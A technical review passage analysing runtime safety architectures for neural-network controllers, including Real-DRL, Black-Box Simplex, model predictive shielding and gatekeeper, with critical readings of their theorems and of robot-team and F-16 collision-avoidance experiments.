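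The paper also compares complete systems on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, after 4,500 episodes of learning. The robot had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with obstacles and patches of ice. Two of the comparison systems, CLF-DRL and Phy-DRL, had no backup. CLF-DRL uses a reward that encourages stability, and Phy-DRL adds a learned correction to a fixed physics-based rule.

| System | Outcome | Waypoints | Travel time | Energy |
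|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | Hit an obstacle | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Hit an obstacle | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Arrived | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Arrived | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Real-DRL clearly did best, but the paper reports a single outcome for each system. A fall or a collision in one run is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

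The safety set in this test also does not rule out a fall. It allows the height of the robot's center of mass to differ from the commanded height by up to 0.6 m. The commanded height was 0.3 m in the group's other Go2 studies. If it was the same here, a robot lying flat on the ground would still meet the height limit, and its height alone would not trigger the teacher. The tilt limits would catch some falls, but not a robot that sinks straight down.

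Obstacles are not part of the safety set either. The robot avoids them by following a planned route, and the theorem covers only how closely it follows that route. In Cai and colleagues' earlier Go2 tests, for example, their own system hit an obstacle after 1,500 episodes of learning. It completed the course in 48.6 seconds after 3,000 episodes and in 45.4 seconds after 4,500, while the teacher alone took 59.3 seconds.

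The real robot was a Unitree A1 walking indoors. Its student had first trained in a simulator at 0.6 m/s and then had to walk at 0.35 m/s, so learning from scratch has been shown only in simulation. Under the trained network, the real robot left the safety set both when the network stayed fixed and when it kept learning without a backup. The robot stayed inside the set with Real-DRL. Mao and colleagues then tried three combinations of disturbances, including a load of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back, kicks, a side push and random changes to the student's commands. The robot remained safe in all three.

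One combination included a real denial-of-service fault, in which the robot's computing platform stopped responding properly. The robot's survival is encouraging, but the runtime learning machine's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the computing hardware, sensors and operating system work correctly.

### Learning from the backup's commands

Phan and colleagues kept the baseline controller's commands out of Neural Simplex's training data so that the neural controller would not learn to imitate the baseline. Real-DRL does train its student on the teacher's commands, but the student still outperformed the teacher. On the Go2 course, the student was 18% faster and used 19% less energy.

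One reason may be that DDPG learns only the value of the commands in its samples and does not copy them. The teacher's samples also come only from outside L, so the student's own experience shapes its behavior in ordinary conditions.

In Real-DRL's cart-pole test, students given the teacher's samples learned faster and earned more reward than students that learned only from their own experience. Cao and colleagues found the same with the runtime learning machine, using two starting states and ten random seeds.

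The students also became fairly independent of the teacher. After five episodes, the cart-pole student could keep the plant in the safety set without the teacher from all five starting states tested. After 50 episodes, the teacher rarely intervened. The student on the real robot could walk safely without the teacher after 20 episodes, or 300 seconds. These results are surprising given the pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues, in which every network trained on the backup's replacement commands failed when it ran without the backup.

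Real-DRL's training data have the same weakness as the data in that experiment. According to the pseudocode, the software stores a student's command only if the next state is still in L. The command that takes the plant out of L never enters either store, so the student does not learn its effect directly.

The reward probably makes up for much of this. On the cart-pole, the student gains points when an energy-like function of the state falls and loses points when it rises, so a student that drifts outward is penalized many times before it reaches the boundary. The missing samples could matter much more under a reward without these early penalties.

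None of these experiments compares the teacher's samples with the simulated, penalized samples of Neural Simplex. The Go2 test includes a system labeled Neural Simplex, but the group says the network in that architecture cannot learn from its backup, and does not mention retraining in shadow mode. The closest evidence comes from the microgrid, where Damare and colleagues found the two kinds of samples about equally useful.

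Errors in the model cannot affect the teacher's samples, which is a clear advantage for a robot on unfamiliar ground. The droop controller's samples had the same advantage on the microgrid, and samples of the student's boundary-crossing commands would share it. Because the trigger checks states, not commands, the plant has already carried out each of these commands by the time the teacher takes over. The software could store the real outcome with a penalty, without simulating anything.

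## Black-Box Simplex: a safe plan kept in store

Unlike Neural Simplex and the barrier-certificate design, Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues released in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022, does not need a baseline controller that has been proved safe. Its baseline controller can be a neural network, a numerical optimizer or a program with bugs. It also does not depend on a last-minute computation succeeding. Real-DRL does, because it computes its backup when the plant gets close to danger, and its published procedure has no step for a failed computation.

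The baseline controller produces plans, which are short lists of commands. The decision module checks each plan before the plant uses it, and always stores one plan that has passed. If a new plan fails the check, the plant carries out the rest of the stored plan.

### The five-step rule

Write s for the plant's state and w for a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that the controllers cannot predict. The state one period after command a is f(s, a, w). The decision module starts each control period with a stored plan p, and the software then goes through five steps:

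1. The advanced controller proposes a command a.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a candidate plan q, whose first command is a.
3. The decision module checks q. If q passes, it replaces p. Otherwise p stays.
4. The decision module sends the first command of p to the plant and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, the module sends it but keeps it in the list.
5. The plant moves to its next state.

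Step 4 means that a plan never runs out, because its last command repeats until a new plan passes.

Some controllers already produce lists of commands. Model predictive control, for example, computes the best commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one, and computes again. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues) explains how to get a list from a controller that gives one command at a time, by running it on a simulated plant and recording its commands. The paper keeps the two controllers separate, although both are unproven, so that the baseline controller can stay simple and ignore the mission.

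### The braking vehicle with a stored plan

The vehicle from the first section is again 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, with a control period of one second. "Brake" means decelerating at 2 m/s². "Coast" and "hold" both mean zero acceleration, "coast" when the vehicle is moving and "hold" when it is stationary. The stored plan is "brake, brake, hold", which would stop the vehicle 6 m from the wall. The network proposes to coast for three periods and then back up.

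| State | Candidate plan | Where it leads | Command sent | Plan left in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 4 m/s | coast, brake, brake, hold | Stops 2 m from the wall | coast | brake, brake, hold |
| 6 m, 4 m/s | coast, brake, brake, hold | Hits the wall | brake | brake, hold |
| 3 m, 2 m/s | coast, brake, hold | Touches the wall | brake | hold |
| 2 m, at rest | back up, stop, hold | Stops farther away | back up | stop, hold |

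At 6 m, the decision module rejects the candidate and falls back on the rest of the plan it accepted one period earlier. The vehicle stops with 2 m to spare.

A faulty baseline controller would have reduced performance but not safety. If its first plan had been "coast, accelerate, hold", the decision module would have rejected it, and the vehicle would have started braking at 10 m.

The last row shows control returning to the network without a separate reverse switching condition. In Neural Simplex, the network's first command after a return could reach the plant unchecked. That cannot happen in Black-Box Simplex, because the command that reaches the plant is always the first entry of a checked list. This holds even if the network chooses commands at random or changes its parameters after the check.

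The drawback is that nothing prevents rapid switching between new and stored plans. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues saw crowded teams of simulated robots repeatedly switch back and forth without making progress.

### What the decision module has to check

Mehmood and colleagues call a state admissible if it meets all the plant's operating limits, including the safety limits. Their central definition is the permanently safe command sequence:

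A plan is permanently safe from state s if s and every later state are admissible, whatever the disturbances, when the plant carries out its commands in order and then repeats the last one forever.

A decision module is correct if it accepts only plans that are permanently safe from the current state. A correct module can still reject some safe plans.

The decision module cannot simulate forever, so it computes only the states that the plan leads to, by simulation or with reachable sets. The check also requires an argument that the last command is safe from there on. For the vehicle, the argument is that a stationary vehicle with zero acceleration stays where it is. Other plans could end with a car pulling over and stopping, a drone landing, or a group of aircraft flying in circles that do not intersect.

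The designers still have to prove this in advance, but the proof covers only how plans end, whereas a proof of the baseline controller has to cover every state in which that controller might take over.

### The safety theorem

The theorem assumes that the decision module is correct and starts with a plan that is permanently safe from the plant's initial state. Under these assumptions, every state the plant reaches is admissible, whatever the two controllers produce.

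The proof is by induction on the claim that, at the start of each period, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state.

- The claim is true in the first period by assumption.
- If the decision module replaces the stored plan in step 3, the new plan is permanently safe because the module is correct.
- After the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. Any state it can lead to is one that the full plan could have led to, and the definition already covers those states for every disturbance.

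The claim therefore holds in every period, and a state with a permanently safe plan is itself admissible.

The original Simplex proof shows that the plant stays in a recoverable region, which someone has to compute. The Black-Box Simplex proof does not use such a region because the plant only needs one safe plan from its current state.

The theorem covers only the ends of control periods, so, as in the original design, a careful check also covers the motion in between.

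### The transparency theorem and its stronger conditions

A decision module that rejects every plan is correct, and the vehicle would then stop 6 m from the wall and stay there. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps control. It uses three more definitions:

- A command is recoverable if, whatever the disturbance, a permanently safe plan exists from the next state.
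- A baseline controller is optimal if it finds a permanently safe plan beginning with the advanced controller's command whenever one exists.
- A decision module is optimal if it accepts every permanently safe plan and rejects all others.

If the advanced controller's command is recoverable in every state the plant encounters, and the baseline controller and decision module are both optimal, the plant receives only the advanced controller's commands.

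The proof follows the five steps. Because the command is recoverable, a permanently safe plan starts with that command. The optimal baseline controller finds such a plan, the optimal decision module accepts it, and step 4 sends its first command to the plant.

The first step in this proof has a gap when there are disturbances. Suppose a fixed-wing drone is flying toward a wide pillar, and a gust just before the pillar will push it left or right. The drone can then avoid the pillar by veering the way it was pushed, but veering the other way leads to a crash. A safe plan exists after either gust, so flying on is recoverable by the definition. But the baseline controller has to write the whole plan before the gust arrives, and no single plan works in both cases.

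The theorem holds for plants without disturbances. It also holds for plants with disturbances if "recoverable" means that a single permanently safe plan begins with the command. Sheikhi and colleagues amended the proof by assuming that a safe plan exists at the start, but that assumption does not fill this gap.

Transparency requires far stronger conditions than safety. The safety theorem holds for any baseline controller, but transparency requires one that finds a safe plan whenever one exists. The numerical optimizers that Mehmood and colleagues use do not guarantee this. Suppose the vehicle's baseline controller always plans to brake at 1 m/s². After coasting to 6 m, it would need 8 m to stop, so the decision module would reject its plan, although harder braking would have made coasting safe.

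An optimal checker is just as hard to achieve. Computed reachable sets usually include some states that the plant cannot reach, so a checker that relies on them rejects some safe plans. A checker that sometimes runs out of time is not optimal either.

The result is more useful when applied to each period separately. Whenever the baseline controller finds a safe plan and the decision module accepts it, the system applies the advanced controller's command, even if the same software failed a period earlier. The theorem does not determine how often this will happen.

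### When a controller hangs or a check runs late

An unproven controller may give no answer at all, if it gets stuck in an endless loop, for instance. Mehmood and colleagues suggest setting a time limit, after which the decision module assumes a default plan. The default has to pass the check like any other plan. They also suggest running the controllers on separate hardware, so that they cannot crash the operating system that the decision module needs.

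If the check takes too long, the decision module stops it and rejects the candidate. The stored plan is ready, and using it only requires reading the next entry in a list. This is an advantage over designs that have to start a backup program in an emergency, which is the step that failed in the SOTER drone crashes.

Late checks therefore affect performance but not safety, as long as the decision module itself sends a command every period. Sheikhi and colleagues add that the architecture is a poor fit for a plant whose checks often time out, because the advanced controller would repeatedly have to give up control.

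The formal model also treats the five steps as instantaneous, but the plant moves while the software computes. If the computation takes 0.1 s, the vehicle at 4 m/s is 0.4 m closer to the wall than the position used in the check. Designers can handle this by checking each plan from the state predicted for the moment its first command takes effect.

### What still has to be right

Black-Box Simplex drops the proof of the baseline controller and the advance computation of the recoverable region, and it returns control without a manual reset. The safety theorem still depends on four things:

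- **The model.** A wet road can still turn an approved plan into a crash.
- **The state.** So can a range sensor that reads too long.
- **The decision module.** This includes the checking software, the argument about the last command, and the computer that runs them.
- **The first plan.** Somebody has to supply a permanently safe plan for the starting state.

Sheikhi and colleagues argue that the first plan should be much easier to provide than a verified controller, because it only has to work from one state. For a robot that starts at rest, a plan to stay still may be enough.

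The checking software must not fail, and it is now more complex than a test against a stored region. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the plant. Machines whose controllers nobody knows how to verify often have a reliable simulator.

### Disturbances that never stop

A list of commands cannot react to what happens while the plant carries it out. Suppose the vehicle is stationary 2 m from the wall and an unknown push, such as wind, can accelerate it at up to 0.1 m/s² in either direction. If the push stays at its maximum toward the wall, a vehicle that repeats "hold" reaches the wall in about 6.3 seconds.

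If there is a second wall behind the vehicle, no permanently safe plan exists. Every plan ends by repeating one command forever, and for any such command, some constant push makes the total acceleration nonzero, so the vehicle eventually hits one of the walls. Replanning every period does not help, because each new plan fails the check for the same reason. The safety theorem is still true, but it cannot be applied here because the first plan it requires does not exist.

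Yet the vehicle is easy to keep safe with feedback, meaning commands that depend on the measured state. Let y be its distance from the stopping point in meters and v its speed in meters per second. If the controller sets the acceleration to

a = −(y + 1.5v)

once per second, the vehicle never moves more than 0.1 m from the stopping point, even if the push changes every period.

A fixed list of commands can keep an inverted pendulum upright only if the pendulum starts perfectly balanced and nothing touches it.

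One solution requires no change to Black-Box Simplex. Mehmood and colleagues treat the plant and its low-level controller as one unit, so a command can be "stay at this position" instead of an acceleration. Repeating that command forever keeps the plant under continuous feedback control. But someone must then prove that the low-level controller can hold the position, which is a smaller version of the proof that the architecture was meant to avoid.

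The paper also mentions ending a plan near a resting point and letting a locally stable controller take over. This would work for the pendulum, but the paper's formal definition only allows a plan to end in a repeated command.

Control engineers usually store rules instead of commands. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) gives the standard form,

aₖ = vₖ + K(sₖ − zₖ),

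where vₖ is the planned command, zₖ the planned state, sₖ the real state, and K a matrix that steers the plant back toward the plan. The real states then stay in a "tube" around the planned ones, and the designer checks the whole tube. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), the stored backup is a feedback law of this general kind. It respects all limits for a fixed number of periods under every allowed disturbance and then returns the plant to the safe set, where the same law can start again. Storing such rules in Black-Box Simplex would keep the induction intact, provided that the decision module checks the rules as they will actually run.

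### Other ways to keep a backup plan

Before Mehmood and colleagues, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) had already used the rest of an earlier plan as a fallback, in the predictive safety filter of *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. In every period, the filter searches for a plan that respects all limits and ends in a terminal set, meaning a set of states in which a known local controller keeps the plant safe. Among such plans, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the learned controller's proposal. If the search fails, the filter solves a shorter version of the problem, which the rest of the last plan is guaranteed to satisfy.

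Black-Box Simplex replaces a command that the filter would only adjust. When the network outputs a command to coast at 6 m, Black-Box Simplex brakes at 2 m/s², although braking at about 0.9 m/s² would be enough. To find this smaller correction, the filter has to solve a constrained optimization problem in every period. Black-Box Simplex only has to check a plan, which can come from any source.

The terminal set also makes model errors easier to handle, because the local controller can use feedback. To allow for errors during the plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits further at each step, but by smaller and smaller amounts because feedback will correct part of each error. Their settings for a simulated pendulum shrink the limits by about 38% by the end of a 20-step plan. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that the terminal set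 can be small and simple, since planning extends the region from which the plant can reach it.

Contingency model predictive control prepares for one particular emergency. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) computes a normal plan together with a plan for avoiding the hazard. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) describes the two plans as sharing their first command, much as in Black-Box Simplex. Unlike in Black-Box Simplex, one optimization produces both plans, so the need for an escape influences normal driving. In the 2019 experiment, an automated vehicle took a turn more cautiously because the road there might be icy.

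The vehicle approaching the wall could prepare for a wet road in the same way. To keep a stopping plan that works at 1 m/s², it would have to brake at about 0.5 m/s² right away instead of coasting. In Black-Box Simplex, the advanced controller gets no such warning and continues until the decision module rejects a plan. But contingency control protects only against the hazards its designers identified. Mehmood and colleagues also point out that both of its plans must come from its own kind of optimizer.

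Their discussion of related work does not mention model predictive shielding, which is closer to their design. That method, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), simulates the learned controller's command for one period, followed by a backup policy. If the backup safely reaches a known invariant set, where a proven controller can keep the plant, the learned command goes through. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The part of the backup that drives the plant to the invariant set needs no proof and can be a trained network. An unproven backup with a run-time check was therefore not new in 2021.

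Shielding reruns the backup policy when it is needed, while Black-Box Simplex replays the commands it has already checked. The results are the same if the plant and the policy are both deterministic. They can differ if the backup is an optimizer that finds another answer the second time, or if the backup hangs. Replaying the stored commands is safer in those cases, but a policy that runs again can respond to drift.

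Bastani's proof assumes a deterministic plant. When disturbances are random, a single simulation cannot show what will happen. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) therefore uses a feedback controller as the backup and estimates its tube from many simulated runs. Its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The method most similar to Black-Box Simplex is gatekeeper, which Agrawal and Panagou (2025) describe in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*. It joins the start of the advanced controller's planned path to a backup path that ends in a known safe set. If the combined path is safe, gatekeeper commits to it. Otherwise it keeps following the last path it committed to. Like the predictive filter, it needs a proven controller for the final set. It also needs the advanced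 controller's planned path for some time ahead, whereas Black-Box Simplex needs only one command.

The longer path can prevent unnecessary interventions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that checks only whether the system can switch to the backup after one period. Gatekeeper also checks later switching times. In the three-state example of Miller and colleagues, the baseline controller would cause an accident if it took over after one step of the advanced controller, but it is safe after two. Shielding blocks the advanced controller there, while gatekeeper lets it act. Black-Box Simplex can do either, depending on whether its baseline controller includes the advanced controller's second command in the plan.

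## Black-Box Simplex tested: robot teams and groups of aircraft

Black-Box Simplex allows for a backup controller that can fail, so a useful test must include such failures. Sheikhi and colleagues describe two simulation studies that do this. In the first, the backup, or baseline controller, is a numerical optimizer that steers a team of robots. In the second, it is a set of neural networks trained to keep two aircraft apart but used with up to 15. In both studies, one decision module oversees the whole group, so a plan lists commands for every robot or aircraft.

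### Robots crossing a circle

The robots start at rest, evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each must reach the point on the opposite side. If they all drove straight there, they would meet in the middle. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 units of each other. The control period is 0.3 seconds, the top speed is 2 units per second, and each command sets an acceleration of up to 1.5 units per second squared.

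Both controllers use model predictive control, choosing the accelerations that minimize an objective function for the whole team over the next ten periods. The advanced controller's function increases with the robots' distances from their targets, and the baseline controller's decreases when the robots head out of the circle. Both functions also include a term that grows when two robots get close. This term discourages collisions but does not rule them out, and the optimizer can stop at a poor solution. Sheikhi and colleagues made failures more likely by limiting the optimizer's iterations.

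A candidate plan starts with the advanced controller's command, continues with the baseline controller's commands, and ends with zero acceleration. A robot with zero acceleration keeps its velocity, so at the end of a plan the robots drift on forever instead of stopping. The decision module accepts a plan that passes two tests:

1. In every predicted state, all pairs of robots are at least 1.7 units apart.
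2. In the last predicted state, no two robots' paths cross if the robots keep going in straight lines.

In a run with seven robots, the baseline controller failed in period 11, when its plan would have left two robots on crossing paths. The decision module rejected that plan, and the robots followed the stored plan out of the circle without colliding. Sheikhi and colleagues kept the advanced controller from regaining control in this run to show the stored plan working on its own.

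In a harder run with 12 robots, control could return to the advanced controller. The decision module rejected 10 plans, but all the robots reached their targets. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed.

### Paths that never cross can still be too close

The second test is meant to guarantee that the robots stay safe after the plan ends. It would work if the robots were points, but they have to stay 1.7 units apart. If two robots drive in opposite directions along parallel lines 1 unit apart, their paths never cross, so they pass the test even though they come too close to each other. A robot that drifts past a parked one at the same distance also passes. The decision module as described can therefore accept a plan that is not permanently safe, and the safety theorem does not cover such a plan.

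The test also rejects some safe plans, because two robots can safely cross the same point at different times. This matters more in large teams, because a single crossing is enough to reject the plan for everyone and there are more pairs of robots whose paths might cross. Seven robots form 21 pairs, 12 form 66 and 16 form 120.

One formula would fix both problems. For two robots at the end of a plan, let r be their relative position and u their relative velocity. If r · u ≥ 0, the distance between them never shrinks. Otherwise the smallest distance they will reach is

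√(|r|² − (r · u)² / |u|²),

which the decision module can compare with 1.7. A plan could also end with the robots at rest. A robot can stop from top speed in 1.33 seconds, and parked robots need no argument about paths.

The first test has a smaller gap, because it checks distances only at the ends of control periods. Two robots that pass each other at top speed move 1.2 units relative to each other in one period, so they could be 1.7 units apart at both ends of the period but only 1.59 in the middle. The 12-robot run cleared the limit by only 0.024 units, too little to rule out a dip below it between checks. Requiring at least 1.81 units at the ends of the periods would rule that out.

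### Sensor error and disturbances

Sheikhi and colleagues also tested a check based on reachable sets on the seven-robot team, whose state has 28 numbers. The check allowed for uncertainty in the robots' positions and movements. They represented the sets as zonotopes, shapes that a computer can update quickly when the plant's equations are linear. Only the decision module, not the controllers, took the uncertainty into account.

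In the first case, each robot's measured position and velocity could be wrong by up to 0.1. Computing the bounds of the reachable set over the whole plan took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. In the second case, a disturbance could change each component of each robot's position and velocity by up to 0.02 in every period. The same computation took about 2 milliseconds, although the description of the set grew with every step. Both times are far shorter than the 300-millisecond control period, but they exclude the optimizers' running times, which the study does not report.

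These calculations cover the plan's duration, about 12 periods, but a permanently safe plan must also stay safe afterwards. An error in the measured velocity keeps widening the set of possible positions after the plan ends. The decision module could handle this by applying the closest-distance formula to the worst velocities in the set, but Sheikhi and colleagues do not describe such a step.

The second case is worse because the disturbances add up. After 12 periods, they can change a component of a robot's velocity by 0.24. After 100 periods, or 30 seconds, the change can reach 2, enough to stop a robot that was leaving at top speed. Further disturbances can then push it back toward the others. No plan that ends in zero acceleration is permanently safe if such disturbances continue forever. The timing results are good evidence that the finite part of the check is fast, but they do not extend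 the safety theorem to disturbed robots. Extending the theorem would require a final command that uses feedback, such as "hold this position".

### Networks built for two aircraft

The second study uses a detailed model of the F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a large circle, all at the same altitude, and fly toward the center at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller steers each one straight toward a point beyond the opposite side of the circle, which would make them all collide in the middle. The control period is two seconds. The first stored plan has every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

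The baseline controller comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which engineers later compressed into 45 small neural networks. The possible advisories are no action, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. In a group, each aircraft runs a copy of the system for every other aircraft and follows the advice about the closest one.

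This controller is hard to trust because nobody has proved that it prevents collisions, and most analysis of it has involved only two aircraft. The networks also rely on the assumption that an aircraft starts turning at once, but an F-16 has to roll first.

Bak and Tran (2022) showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the networks can fail even under the conditions they were built for. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and a single intruder flying in a straight line, then worked backward from near-collisions to find starting positions that lead to them. They usually found such a position within a minute. In one case, an aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

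Such failures are rare in random tests. Bak and Tran found about 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. They could prove safety only for a version of the system with rounded inputs, and only at certain speeds. One proof covers a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers a protected aircraft flying at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185. Neither proof covers the speed of the F-16s in the group study.

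To build a plan, the baseline controller simulates the group and queries the networks for new advice at each step, until the aircraft reach a configuration that should stay safe. The decision module then checks that every aircraft stays within the limits of the flight model and that every pair keeps the required distance. At the end of the plan, every aircraft must have a roll angle below 15 degrees, and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds.

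Sheikhi and colleagues compared the networks with and without Black-Box Simplex, requiring aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. A distance below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Diameter of the circle | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
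| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks failed with one more aircraft than they were designed for. With four aircraft, the networks succeeded but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft much closer to the advanced controller's straight paths. With 15 aircraft, it produced a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

In a seven-aircraft scenario, the networks alone let two aircraft come within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions when the required distance between aircraft was set to 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and the aircraft flew closer together as the requirement fell. Changing this distance meant changing one number in the decision module, whereas the original collision-avoidance system would have needed a new table and new networks.

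The demonstrations are impressive, but each is a single run from a perfectly symmetrical start, with no wind or sensor error. The decision module also controls every aircraft in the group, which is easier than ACAS Xu's task of avoiding an intruder it does not control.

### What "provably" covers

According to Sheikhi and colleagues, the neural networks in this study "provably prevent collisions". The proof is the safety theorem, which applies only if the decision module never accepts an unsafe plan. In this study, that condition depends on an argument about aircraft flying apart and on a numerical simulation.

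The argument is sound for aircraft that fly straight at constant speed. If their relative position is r and their relative velocity is u, the squared distance after time t is |r + ut|². Its graph is a parabola that opens upward, so once the distance starts to grow, it keeps growing.

But an F-16 that held a roll angle just below 15 degrees at 807 feet per second would still turn by about 0.6 degrees per second and complete a circle in about ten minutes. Two aircraft turning like this could move apart for several seconds and later meet. So the last command in the plan has to level the wings and keep them level. Sheikhi and colleagues assume straight and level flight after the plan, but they do not say which command the aircraft would repeat.

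The simulation is less reliable. It uses a standard numerical method, SciPy's *RK45*, with the default tolerances. According to the documentation, these keep the estimated new error in each step below about 0.1% of the computed value. For a position 45,000 feet from the center, that allows an error of 45 feet in one step. The real errors are probably much smaller, because fast changes such as rolling force the method to take short steps. But nobody has bounded them, and the 15-aircraft run cleared its limit by only half a foot.

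The experiment apparently used the same model and numerical method to simulate the aircraft and to check the plans, so a simulation error, or a difference between the model and a real F-16, would not have shown up in the reported distances.

The simplest remedy is to require a larger distance, and the seven-aircraft runs show how easily a designer can change it. The designer would still have to establish how large the errors can get. A reachable-set calculation would give a rigorous bound, but Sheikhi and colleagues doubt that an existing tool could handle the 240 variables of the 15-aircraft group. They may be too pessimistic, because once a plan fixes every aircraft's commands, the motion of each aircraft in this model does not depend on the others. The calculation therefore splits into 15 separate problems with 16 variables each, though these are still hard because the equations are nonlinear.

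### Seven seconds of lookahead

The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor can simulate 110 seconds of flight in a two-second control period. If it simulates 15 aircraft one after another, it can cover about 7 seconds of flight for each.

This is far too short, because the aircraft need 56 seconds to reach the center of the 90,000-foot circle, and a plan that takes them past each other must last longer. Simulating 15 aircraft for 56 seconds takes about 15 seconds, or almost eight control periods.

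A plan that turns back before the center would not fit either. In this symmetrical formation, the distances between aircraft start to grow only when the aircraft head away from the center. To do that, they would have to turn by more than 90 degrees, which takes at least 30 seconds at the networks' strongest turn rate. A decision module with 7 seconds of lookahead would therefore reject the first candidate plans and leave the aircraft flying safely in their initial circles without making progress.

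The baseline controller also has to simulate the flight to produce the plan, and a trusted decision module should not rely on that simulation, so it has to run its own. If both simulations run on the same processor, the lookahead falls below 4 seconds.

The study does not claim that the 15-aircraft version met its two-second deadline, and the simulation could pause until the computation finished. Faster hardware would probably solve the problem. With one processor per aircraft, the decision module could look 110 seconds ahead, about the time needed to cross the whole circle. Compiled code would also run much faster than the study's Python.

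### Livelock between the two controllers

In both studies, the decision module accepts or rejects a plan for the whole group. If two robots out of 16 are heading for a collision, all 16 go back to the stored plan.

Sheikhi and colleagues noticed that this keeps a crowded team moving back and forth. The stored plan sends every robot out of the circle, including those with a clear path to their targets. Once the robots are far enough apart for a new plan to pass the check, the advanced controller turns them around. They meet again a few steps later, the decision module rejects the next plan, and the cycle repeats. The researchers compare this to a livelock, in which the parts of a system keep acting without making progress.

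The safety theorem does not rule out livelock, because robots can shuttle back and forth forever without colliding. The transparency theorem does not rule it out either, because it assumes that the advanced controller only gives recoverable commands, and this assumption fails when robots are crowded together.

A stricter rule for returning control, like the one in Neural Simplex, would probably slow the cycle without ending it. Such a rule prevents rapid switching near the boundary, but robots that wait longer before turning around can still meet in the same crowd.

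### Command blending

The remedy that Sheikhi and colleagues propose is command blending, which lets some robots follow the new plan while others go back to the stored one. When the decision module rejects a new plan, it proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one robot and replaces all of that robot's commands with its commands from the stored plan.
2. It checks the mixed plan for the whole team.
3. If the plan fails, it picks another robot that still has its new commands and repeats the process.

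The check must be repeated because solving one conflict can create another. Suppose the new plan would make robots A and B collide, so A goes back to its stored commands. Those commands were safe alongside the other robots' stored commands, but they may now take A into the path of robot C, which is still following the new plan. C may then have to go back to its stored commands too.

The procedure always ends because it picks a different robot each time. In a team of n robots, all of them have gone back to the stored plan after at most n rounds. The mixed plan is then the same as the stored plan, which has already passed the check.

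The safety proof does not change, since the theorem allows any plan that has passed a correct check, wherever its commands came from. The order in which robots revert affects only performance. Sheikhi and colleagues pick one of the two robots about to collide and revert it. This keeps the number of checks low but may not find the best mixture of commands. A robot that has reverted does not get its new commands back in the same period, even if a later change would have made them safe.

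Blending takes more computing time because the decision module may have to repeat its check many times. If time runs out, the module can use the stored plan for every robot. The repeated checks can also take fairly little computation, because each robot's motion is independent of the others once the commands are fixed. The module could compute two paths per robot and then only compare distances for each mixture.

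Sheikhi and colleagues tested teams of 11 to 16 robots for 200 control periods (one minute). Success is the share of robots that ended at or very near their targets, and the distances are averages over the team.

| Robots | Success without blending | Success with blending | Final distance without blending | Final distance with blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8% | 99% | 22.9 | 0.1 |
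| 13 | 0% | 94% | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 88% | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0% | 80% | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0% | 59% | 24.3 | 10.0 |

Blending made a large difference. Without it, no robot in teams of 13 or more ever reached its target. If the circle still had a radius of 10, the robots in these teams started 20 units from their targets and, on average, ended up farther away. With blending, robots outside a conflict can keep going, and each one that gets through probably leaves more room for the rest.

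All 12 robots arrived in the earlier run, but the average success rate without blending was only 8% in these results, so that run either succeeded by chance or used different settings.

Sheikhi and colleagues report 20 runs per setting, but this number is uncertain. For 11 and 12 robots without blending, the printed averages and standard deviations match 5 and 1 completely successful runs out of 12, respectively. The blended results fit 20 runs. The gap between the methods is much too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

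A more serious complication is that the test for crossing paths rejects some safe plans, more often in larger teams, so it may have caused part of the livelock. A test based on the closest distance might have let the original method do better. The results also don't include minimum separations, so they measure progress but not safety.

Blending is a poor fit for tasks in which all robots must act together or not at all, and it still needs a single decision module with access to every robot's state and plan. The distributed architecture of Mehmood and colleagues instead gives each robot its own decision module, but it requires a verified baseline controller.

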